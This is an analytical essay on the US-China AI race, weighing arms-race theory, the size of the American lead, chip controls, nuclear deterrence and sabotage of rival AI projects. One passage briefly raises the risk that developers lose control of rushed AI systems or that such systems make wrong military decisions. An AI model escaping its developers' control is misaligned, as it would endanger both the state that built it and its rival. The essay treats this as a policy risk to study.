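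Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011), in *Just Part of the Game?*, asked whether rivalry causes both arms races and wars. Countries with a long history of hostility are more likely to arm against each other and to fight. They found that this history accounted for most of the simple link between races and wars, and that a race added to the risk of war mainly in long-running rivalries.

### Why such figures can't show that racing was a mistake

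Gray's objection that states arm against the enemies they expect to fight applies to all of these studies. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be, even when arming prevents wars. Suppose there are 100 hostile pairs of countries and 100 friendly ones. A hostile pair has a 40% chance of war if it does not arm, and arming cuts this to 30%. A friendly pair has a 2% chance either way. If 80 of the hostile pairs and 5 of the friendly ones arm, the expected totals are:

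| | Pairs | Expected wars | Share that fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that arm | 85 | 24.1 | 28% |
| Pairs that do not arm | 115 | 9.9 | 9% |

The pairs that arm fight about three times as often as those that don't, even though arming makes every hostile pair safer. Comparing only the hostile pairs would reveal this benefit, which is why researchers study rivals separately. But the method works only if they can measure how hostile a pair is. Among rivals, the pairs that arm are probably the ones that fear each other most, and some of their fear comes from intelligence and private threats that datasets don't record.

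Deliberate policy may also be a common cause of arms buildups and crises. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the great powers used their pre-1914 buildups to deter and coerce each other, and were not caught in a spiral their leaders couldn't control. If so, the same ambitions produced both the arms and the crises, and the two would be correlated whether or not the weapons made the crises worse.

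*Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) gives a similar warning, based on a model in which rivals take turns choosing their moves. It finds that arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, and that in some circumstances the absence of a race can lead to violence. The model does not show how common those circumstances are. They are also hard to identify in a dataset, where an attack on a country that failed to arm may simply appear as a war without a race.

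Even firm proof that racing causes wars would not settle Glaser's question, since a state may have good reason to accept a higher risk of war, as Britain arguably did in the late 1930s. Answering it also requires knowing what else each government could have done, which figures on spending and disputes don't show. A study of this kind counts the Anglo-German naval race as one race, although Britain had good reason to join it and Germany had little reason to start it.

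## The argument for racing in AI, and whether a lead would last

People who want the United States to race in AI mostly think it is in the position Britain faced before 1914. They believe a dangerous rival is already building, so the only question is whether to stay ahead.

### The advocates

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known version of this case in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human scientists) will squeeze decades of military research into a few years. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

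He expects China to make an all-out effort once its leaders see what is at stake. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could hold power indefinitely, because robot police would never rebel. He doubts a treaty would work, since a state that secretly broke it might need only months to gain a permanent lead. He also thinks a long lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it controlled its systems. If its lead were only two months, it would not risk the pause.

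Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and gain a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would then use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, credits these two essays more than any others with spreading the case for a race.

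In *Winning the Race*, its July 2025 plan, the White House had the broader aim of getting the world to build on American chips, models and standards. The plan proposed fewer rules and faster permits for data centres. President Trump has since said more bluntly that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). He also said, in September 2026, that winning would help deal with AI's risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

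Amodei has changed his mind about speed, and in September 2026 he called on companies to slow the improvement of their models in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He still wants democracies to lead, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a long-standing advocate of speed, has also said the industry may have to pace itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

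Several of those making this argument have money at stake. Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund focused on AI, as Aalborg University tells students who read his essay. Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. These interests are a reason to check their figures, but they don't make the argument wrong.

### Six premises

The argument has six premises, and each corresponds to a condition in the theory of rational arming:

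1. Advanced AI will give its first holder a large military or political advantage. In Glaser's terms, this is a claim about power and about how easy attack will become.
2. A state can win the lead and keep it long enough to use. This depends on whether the state can outspend or outbuild its rival, and on how quickly the rival can respond.
3. The rival will race whatever the state does. If so, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival would hold back in return for restraint, they are in a coordination game, in which each side races only if the other does.
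4. The rival would misuse a lead. This is a claim about motives, that the rival is greedy or would become so once it had the power.
5. Racing does not create a danger greater than losing. A state has to count the harm its own buildup may cause, including a higher chance of war.
6. No reliable agreement is available. A buildup that is better than doing nothing may still be worse than a treaty that works.

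The argument for racing depends on six conditions. The advantage from winning must be large, or there is little to win, and it must last, or the state pays for a race and ends up level with its rival. The rival must be one that would race even if the state held back, and would do harm with a lead, or the state has much less to fear from restraint. Racing must be no more dangerous than losing, and there must be no workable agreement, or another policy is better.

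Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 53% sure that all six are true. At 80% each, that falls to 26%. A state might still want to race at those odds if losing would be bad enough, but the case for racing would not be obvious. Mateusz, who divides the argument into four theses, complains that people usually discuss only the conclusion and assume the rest.

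### How far ahead the United States is

The claim that a lead would last is easier to test than the others, because researchers can compare American and Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the best American systems at least several months ahead and warned that such estimates were uncertain.

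A follower can also start from open models, whose weights anyone can download. In late 2025 Epoch estimated that these were about three months behind the best models of any kind, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated four to eight months. These estimates depend on which tests researchers choose and which models companies have released. Companies may use a model internally or share it with a few partners before releasing it publicly, so the real lead may be somewhat longer than the measured one.

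Even so, a seven-month lead is much shorter than the leads the advocates want. Aschenbrenner hopes for two years, and Anthropic thinks stricter policy could secure 12 to 24 months by 2028. A six-month pause for safety would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead. The leader would also have to choose between using those months to be careful and using them to build weapons that its rival lacks.

How much a state could do with seven months depends on the capability. Anthropic expects governments to field new capabilities in weeks, which is plausible for software that finds weaknesses in a rival's computer networks. A fleet of drones needs factories, which take longer to build. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it had few of them at first and did not get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe.

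A short lead also raises the chance of losing. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 50, losing −100 and cancelling 0. Running is then better than cancelling only if the chance of winning is above two in three. A runner with a 90% chance would gain 35 on average, and one with an even chance would lose 25.

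Goldstein and Salib were replying to the alarm over DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose r1 model had matched OpenAI's second-best. Many Americans took this as a reason to race harder, but Goldstein and Salib thought a closer contest was a reason to race less. Their conclusion depends on both sides being able to call off the race. If they can't, each should race however poor its odds, so advocates of racing who think no agreement is possible have a reply to the argument.

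### How a follower catches up

A state that reaches a capability after its rival may have a second-mover advantage, because it knows the goal is achievable and can skip the leader's failed attempts. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of an American design that spies had passed to Moscow.

In AI, the cheapest form of copying is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, though it is an interested party. OpenAI made a similar charge against DeepSeek without publishing its evidence, as Goldstein and Salib point out. A distilled model can come close to the original at a fraction of the cost. But it learns mostly what the original could already do, so distillation makes it easier to catch up with the leader than to overtake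 it.

Theft of a model's weights would be far more serious. Aschenbrenner warned that a thief could copy a system able to do AI research and use it with less caution than its owner, perhaps overtaking the owner. He also thought that a company's most valuable research ideas could be passed to a rival in an hour-long phone call. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close because they have access to restricted chips and use American models, an explanation that does not depend on weight theft.

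Copying limits how much racing can extend a lead. Suppose the leader would reach some capability in month 24 and the rival in month 31, but the leader races and gets there in month 18. If the rival works independently, it still arrives in month 31, and the lead grows from seven months to 13. If the rival depends on copying the leader, which takes seven months, it arrives in month 25 and the lead stays at seven months. If the rival gains half of the leader's six-month speed-up, it arrives in month 28 and the lead grows to ten months.

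In all three cases, the leader takes on extra risk by hurrying. If better security doubled the time needed to copy the leader, the lead would grow from seven months to 14 without the leader hurrying. The argument for keeping a lead is therefore partly an argument for guarding secrets, which Aschenbrenner also urged.

### Chips and electricity

Advanced chips are harder to copy than ideas. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to these chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China cannot get the machines that print the finest circuits, and it struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips need. One study estimates that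 stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power for AI as China.

Epoch has found that the computing power behind the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year. At the fourfold rate, it grows elevenfold in about 21 months, so a follower with one-eleventh of the leader's chips could train a model of a given size about that long after the leader. If the follower put three times as large a share of its chips into a single model, the delay would fall to about 11 months. These figures are close to the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. They leave out copying, which may be one reason the measured gap is shorter.

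Chinese companies can also get access to advanced American chips despite export controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, which is possible because American law controls the sale of chips but not their remote use. Washington also allows some sales, including Nvidia's H200 under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach lists looser export controls among the departures from Aschenbrenner's forecast.

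In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected electricity to matter more than chips. He thought the chips China could already make were good enough, and noted that it had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. His view of Chinese chipmaking looks too optimistic so far, but he may still be right about electricity. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to figures cited by Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. If China solved its chip problem, the United States might find electricity the harder constraint.

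### Whether AI research could make a small lead grow

If Chinese companies can reproduce an American model in months, American companies could probably reproduce a Chinese one. When models are easy to copy, a lead is worth less, but falling behind is also less dangerous. Advocates of racing who think that an American lead is fragile and a Chinese one would be permanent have to explain why the two would differ.

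Aschenbrenner argues that AI will take over AI research. Once a company's systems can do its researchers' work, they will build better systems, which will do the research faster. Whoever reaches that point first could then turn even a small lead into a large one.

Suppose AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level of ability, and the follower reaches that level seven months after the leader. In those seven months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 14. But the follower now works at double speed too, so it makes the same progress in the next seven months. The gap in ability has doubled, but the follower is still seven months behind. With a tenfold speed-up, the leader's advantage would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace, and the follower would still be only seven months behind.

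Faster research therefore makes a lead more valuable without necessarily making it longer. A seven-month lead that contains six years of progress might be enough to gain a military advantage, which is the strongest reason to take Aschenbrenner seriously. The lead lengthens only if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did at the same stage, most likely because it is short of chips. If the follower does research at half the leader's speed, progress that took the leader six months takes the follower 12, and a seven-month lag grows to 13 months. The follower could also close the whole gap at once by stealing the leader's model weights.

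There is some evidence that this process has begun. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a report on the subject that Anthropic had published on 4 June. According to Fudan University's summary, the length of task that models could handle was doubling about every four months, from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours. One of Anthropic's models had also achieved a 52-fold speed-up in a code optimisation test.

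These are mostly the company's own claims, and tests with a clear score are easier to automate than deciding which research is worth doing. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence about the speed-up today, but it is a good reason to measure the speed-up as well as ask people about it.

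The need for chips may also limit how much AI speeds up research. If half of research time goes on waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up only 1.8 times. Anthropic sees the need for chips as a reason why the American lead should grow, because the country with more chips can run more experiments. That would give the United States an advantage over China, but the same need for chips would make it less likely that either side suddenly pulls far ahead. The measured gap did not show the United States pulling away by May 2026, but that was before the acceleration Amodei describes, so newer comparisons could look different.

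Goldstein and Salib accept that racing harder can benefit a state when each step ahead is worth more than the last. But they think this applies mainly to a state that is already well ahead. When two states are close, the first steps gain little and the rival can match them. A seven-month lead is hard to place in either case, because it might be large if research became ten times faster but is small otherwise.

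### Building AI and using it

A state that leads in building AI models can still trail in using them. Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916, but Germany used them to much greater effect in 1940. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained lasting power from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the economy. In his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it trained enough mechanical engineers to use machine tools widely, even though other countries led in much of the science.

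Suppose one country builds an AI system now and needs 24 months to put it to wide use, while its rival gets an equivalent system seven months later and needs only 12. The rival will reach wide use in month 19, five months before the country that built its system first.

In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are still slightly less capable than American ones, but China has put them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic nevertheless ranks model quality above adoption because it expects better models to drive adoption too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions why model quality should count for more than manufacturing, energy, engineers, logistics and alliances, and asks how a marginal lead in the best model would become military domination. That seems a fair challenge while gains from AI depend on factories and trained people, but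 it would lose force if AI could supply much of the missing skill and labour itself.

### What a state permits

Private companies build most AI systems in the United States. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), by a University of Chicago student, describes the contest with China as mainly a "latent" arms race, over chips, computing power, industry and talent that a state could later turn into weapons. A government can take part in such a race by deciding what its companies may do, without ordering any new systems itself.

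American policy has mostly been to let them go ahead. Ferguson reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to stop states from undermining what it called a national strategy for global AI dominance. In May Trump postponed an order on government review of new models, saying the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way. In June he signed a version under which the government asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. A government is racing when it forgoes a safety rule it would otherwise want because of a rival.

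Companies' interests can also work against a national lead. They want customers abroad, and each new customer might copy their models' answers. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That may protect a lead, but it also reduces the company's sales and slows the spread of American AI, which the White House set out to encourage in its 2025 plan. Licensing chip sales to China, by contrast, earns American companies money but gives their Chinese competitors more computing power. A government that relaxes safety rules to keep its lead while allowing such sales may speed up AI development in both countries and gain little time over its rival.

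## Whether an AI lead could defeat deterrence

A lead in AI is worth racing for only if the leader can do something with it that its rival cannot prevent. Aschenbrenner and others make the strongest claim for such a lead, that the first state with advanced AI could dominate all the rest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to AGI, assumes this. In the model, the state that comes second ends up with almost nothing and cannot retaliate, so waiting makes it no safer. The United States and China can both retaliate today with nuclear weapons, so the assumption holds between them only if AI takes that ability away.

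### Why relative power matters less between nuclear states

Until 1945, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could do the most harm to the enemy's population. A state with a secure second strike can destroy an attacker's cities even while losing the war. James Fearon's chapter *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, applies this point to AI. It gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population. North Korea would need a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power if it had no nuclear weapons, but its arsenal makes it too dangerous to invade. It has not disarmed even though America has thousands more warheads.

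Fearon compares wars between major powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger rival. If AI doubled American output or gave China far better drones, neither country could safely march on the other's capital. They would still have some reason to compete, because a state that is losing on the battlefield has to start raising the risk of nuclear war sooner.

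### A strike that has to work the first time

To defeat deterrence, a state with superior AI would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon doubts that it could do either with much confidence.

*The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, examines whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they said that submarines are the hardest targets because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks, which can move at night and hide in tunnels. An attacker would have to find and destroy all the submarines and trucks at almost the same moment. Missing even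 one submarine could be disastrous, since it can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets. If the chances are independent, it destroys all 100 only 37% of the time. At 99.9% each, it succeeds 90% of the time. Real failures would not be independent, since one mistaken assumption about a sensor could spoil many shots at once. The attacker also would not know its true odds, which is the core of Fearon's argument. The attack would depend on thousands of steps going right, and no state can rehearse it against a live enemy.

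The 2025 model includes a formula for how valuable the prize must be to justify a nuclear first strike. If π is the probability of success and *D* is the damage from retaliation, the prize must be worth more than

(1 − π)*D* / π,

leaving out the cost of the attack itself. With *D* at 1,000 units, a state that is 99% sure of success needs a prize worth about 10. At 90% it needs 111, and at 50% it needs 1,000. A leader who cannot tell whether an AI system's 99% is really 90% might therefore need a prize eleven times larger than the system suggests. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept a machine's word that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

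Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, doubts that a machine could find every weapon a disarming strike would need to destroy. His book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) focuses on sensor fusion, or combining readings from satellites, sonar and other sources to work out which belong to the same object. If three kinds of sensor each pick up ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the readings. If the defender adds ten decoys, the number has 37 digits. Citing results in theoretical computer science, Geist argues that no computer could solve the version of this problem that a disarming strike would pose. He also expects AI to help the side that is hiding, and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes him describing it as a possible "fog of war machine".

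Counting combinations exaggerates the difficulty, because a computer can dismiss most of them, such as any that attribute two readings a thousand miles apart at the same time to one truck. Approximate answers are also good enough for many hard problems, such as planning delivery routes. But a disarming strike leaves almost no room for error, so Geist's argument is much stronger here than for most military uses of AI.

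Missile defence is no easier, because warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and an attacker can surround them with decoys that cost far less than the interceptors sent to destroy them. Even a perfect defence would stop only missiles. Fearon suggests that a frightened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities or release undersea drones near the enemy's ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Such methods might preserve deterrence, but a government would find bombs hidden abroad much harder to control than missiles at home.

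Fearon concludes that the fear of China reaching AGI first does not justify intensive arms racing or a preemptive attack. His argument also implies a limit on what the United States could gain by winning the race. But nuclear deterrence does not protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and a leader in AI might be able to dominate some of them.

### The case that second strikes are getting weaker

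Some specialists thought second strikes were becoming less secure even without AGI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better accuracy and better sensors were undermining the two main ways of protecting missiles, hardening and hiding them. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. Accuracy matters so much because the distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of its power. A missile that lands ten times closer can destroy the same silo with a warhead a thousandth as powerful.

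Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, builds on this work. He thinks a precise attack with small warheads might kill tens of thousands of people rather than the millions that Cold War planners expected, so leaders might be less reluctant to order one. He also thinks AI could make it affordable to look for submarines everywhere at once. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, lasers can reach submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow submarines once they had been found.

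Pimpale's main argument is about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and he imagines interceptors at $100,000 each. But that price would require a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, before counting decoys.

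Pimpale's evidence for even a tenfold fall in costs is weak. At two American rocket companies he examined, research took 28–48% of spending, administration 21–22% and production 31–51%. If AI made research and administration free, costs would still be between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to remove about two-thirds to four-fifths of production costs. Pimpale thinks some of this is possible, because production includes office work and parts bought from suppliers. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But the satellites and interceptors would still take years to build, and a rival a few months behind in AI could use the same methods to make its own missiles and decoys cheaper.

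A large and lasting gap would be more dangerous, because nuclear forces change slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late this century, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). In a thought experiment, a paper published by OpenAI supposes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times faster. By 2040 the technology would have advanced by a century at the old rate, reaching a level previously expected about 50 years after the submarines' planned retirement. Sensors that work in a laboratory would still have to be deployed across an ocean. Still, Fearon's countermeasures are useful only if a state can deploy them in time.

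Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Fearon dismisses superintelligence too quickly. He doubts the value of defining something nobody can yet conceive of, and they reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

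This is a good reason not to be certain, but some of the limits Fearon describes do not depend on how clever the AI is. No system could predict an attack route that a general picks by tossing a coin in a private room, because it would lack the information. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he points out that if AI could do almost anything, racing would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

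### What happens if AI helps only a little

AI may also weaken second strikes without defeating them. A state might then expect retaliation to do less damage than before, but still a great deal. Strategists call efforts to reduce this damage "damage limitation."

Suppose a state would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war if its rival attacked first and 950 if it attacked first itself. In a crisis, attacking would be the better choice only if the state thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 95%. If AI helped it destroy more of the rival's missiles, reducing its loss from attacking first to 400, the threshold would fall to 40%. The state would still have no reason to start a war in calm times, since it would lose 400. But it would be far more likely to attack out of fear, and its rival would know this and have more reason to attack first.

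In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Glaser and Steve Fetter considered whether the United States should try to keep its ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack as China built a larger and better-hidden force. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the situation in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Glaser and Fetter argued that the United States should not pursue damage limitation, because it could already deter a Chinese nuclear attack and would gain little. The attempt would also strain relations and increase the pressure to escalate during a crisis or a conventional war.

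AI could make damage limitation cheaper or more effective, which would weaken doubts that it can work. It would also increase the dangers, because China would have more to fear from a credible capability. The best reply to Glaser and Fetter is Green's account of the late Cold War, in which American pressure on Soviet forces gave Washington a bargaining advantage. A government that found Green convincing might race in military AI for leverage, with no intention of launching a first strike, but it would have to accept a greater risk of accidental war.

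A state whose second strike is weakening can at first respond cheaply and without advanced AI, by building decoys, hanging netting over roads or buying faster trucks for its missiles. Other responses are more dangerous, such as preparing to launch at the first warning of an attack. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident nuclear states are in their second strike, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. If so, an American effort to weaken China's second strike could push Beijing toward the kind of automation Washington should least want.

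Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who criticize Fearon on superintelligence, noted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence might be undermined if a country merely believed a rival could find its hidden weapons. China could therefore start changing its forces years before any American system could actually find its weapons.

### Taiwan and cyber attack

Nuclear weapons mainly protect a state's most vital interests. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, recommends returning to Cold War ideas such as the stability-instability paradox, in which states may be more willing to fight smaller wars when they feel safe from nuclear war.

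An AI lead might matter most in a war over Taiwan. American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable them at the start of an attack. The United States could reduce this danger by dispersing and hiding its conventional missiles, as it does with its nuclear ones. This would take time, so even a short Chinese lead in military AI might be useful if it came at the right moment.

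Fearon expects defenders to benefit more once both sides have similar AI, because an invading force has to expose itself to cross open ground or, in Taiwan's case, open water. He says this is a guess, but it fits the war in Ukraine, where drones have helped stop Russian advances. His argument gives the United States and Taiwan a reason to buy drones, mines and mobile missiles soon, which they could do without racing to build AGI.

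The threat of mutual destruction would not settle who should control Taiwan either. If China cared more about Taiwan than the United States did, it could bid higher in Fearon's auction, and a better American AI model would not make Americans care more.

Winter-Levy worries more about cyber attack than about other threats to nuclear command systems. A bunker 700 metres underground can survive a direct nuclear hit, but a flaw in its software might delay an order to retaliate, giving an attacker more time to find missile submarines and trucks. But such an attack would be hard to carry out. Governments protect these networks better than almost any others, and an intruder might be discovered in the middle of a crisis. The attacker also cannot test its software on the real target without seeming to start a war. As a further safeguard, each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from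 the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed.

AI is also getting better at finding flaws in software. Pimpale thinks Anthropic's Mythos model has shown enough skill at this to threaten the systems that let a government launch its missiles on warning of an attack. He considers it unlikely that anyone could hack these systems outright, but an attacker might confuse or delay them, or make officials trust them less.

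Whether models that are good at finding flaws favour attack over defence depends on whether network owners can use similar models to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker arrives. Winter-Levy calls this an open question, and Fearon presumes that a leap in cyber attack would bring a leap in cyber defence. Skill at finding flaws also does not show that a model could get into nuclear command networks, which governments already keep partly disconnected from outside systems.

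Fearon adds that if two equally matched sides each suspect that the other has tampered with its systems through cyber attacks, neither can be sure that a complicated operation will work, so both may be slower to start one. The danger is greater when one side can clean its own systems and break into the other's.

### Attacking a rival's AI before it is ready

Even if no state could use AI to disarm another, a state that believed otherwise might attack its rival's AI projects first. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival came to dominate it. If it sabotaged the rival's projects, it would lose 30 to retaliation but halve the chance of domination. If it puts the chance without sabotage at 20%, it expects to lose 20 by waiting and 40 by attacking, so it should wait. At 80%, it expects to lose 80 by waiting and 70 by attacking, so it should attack. The state's belief about the technology could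 therefore change its decision even if the technology were the same.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why such an attack may never happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyber attacks might not stop a large programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war. But they think a state might take that risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

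Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sets out three ways to prevent such attacks. One is to *protect and preempt*, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can guard and conceal its data centres, keep spare capacity and protect its researchers, but it has to pay for all this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it left unguarded. Mueller's category also includes attacking the rival's means of attack, which could start the war the state hopes to avoid.

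A state can instead *threaten and respond*, by promising to retaliate. This takes little extra spending for a country that already has powerful armed forces, and it should work well against a missile strike. It works less well against a software fault or a suspicious fire, because the victim may not know who caused it and would be unlikely to risk nuclear war over it.

The remaining option is to *reassure and reward*, so that the rival can tolerate leaving the other state's AI alone. Mueller mentions transparency and joint projects, and cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders could not accept the alternative. He admits that reassurance is hard when two governments distrust each other as much as Washington and Beijing do. A state that leaves its AI exposed to calm its rival also gives up some protection. Spare capacity and better ways of tracing attacks seem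 the safest investments, since they threaten nobody.

China might not want to attack. Mueller thinks it may prefer to let American companies go first, then copy their work and put it to use faster than they do. Sabotage would get in the way of that. He also advises that if a leading state's rival is insecure, the leader should not exaggerate what it will gain from AGI. By that standard, President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins is a poor way to prevent an attack, particularly if Fearon is right that winning would not bring dominance.

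### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage can deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would sabotage any such project, starting with spying and covert interference and going as far as strikes on data centres. They think this threat already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for example by agreeing on which steps would count as escalation and building data centres away from cities.

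Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody carries out the threat, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a state might have to attack whenever its rival seemed close to a decisive lead. That moment would be harder to recognise than a missile launch, because AI progress is gradual and partly secret. A state that set its limit too early would attack ordinary research, and one that set it too late might attack after the rival had already copied its model to many places.

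Sabotage may not work well enough, either. American AI is spread over many sites and several private companies, and Mueller doubts that the government could easily keep it vulnerable, even if officials wanted to. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney critique the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for changes that would let the scheme meet the conditions for deterrence.

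The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a first attack. Mueller and two other RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, argued in 2025 that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI to damage its rival's more valuable one. The leader would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on power stations or military bases, and the follower might doubt that the leader would go that far over a few data centres.

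## When speeding up AI endangers both sides

In the theory of rational arming, weapons do their harm when someone uses them. Building a battleship costs money and may provoke a rival, but the unfinished ship itself doesn't endanger the country building it. Rushing advanced AI might harm the state that builds it as easily as its rival, because developers could lose control of the system, release something that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, or let the system make military decisions that it gets wrong.

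Physicists working on the American atomic bomb had a similar worry. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). His colleagues found this very improbable, but some stayed worried until after the first test in 1945. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

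### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American research organisation RAND, model this problem as a simple game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two states both want AGI, which the researchers define as AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks, and one of them is certain to develop it. Each state chooses either a normal pace or a faster one that gives less attention to safety.

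The state that builds the AI first receives *A*. The other can still adopt what its rival has built, so it receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the slower state's chance falls to *x*. If either races, each loses *c*, because haste makes accidents, misuse and conflict more likely.

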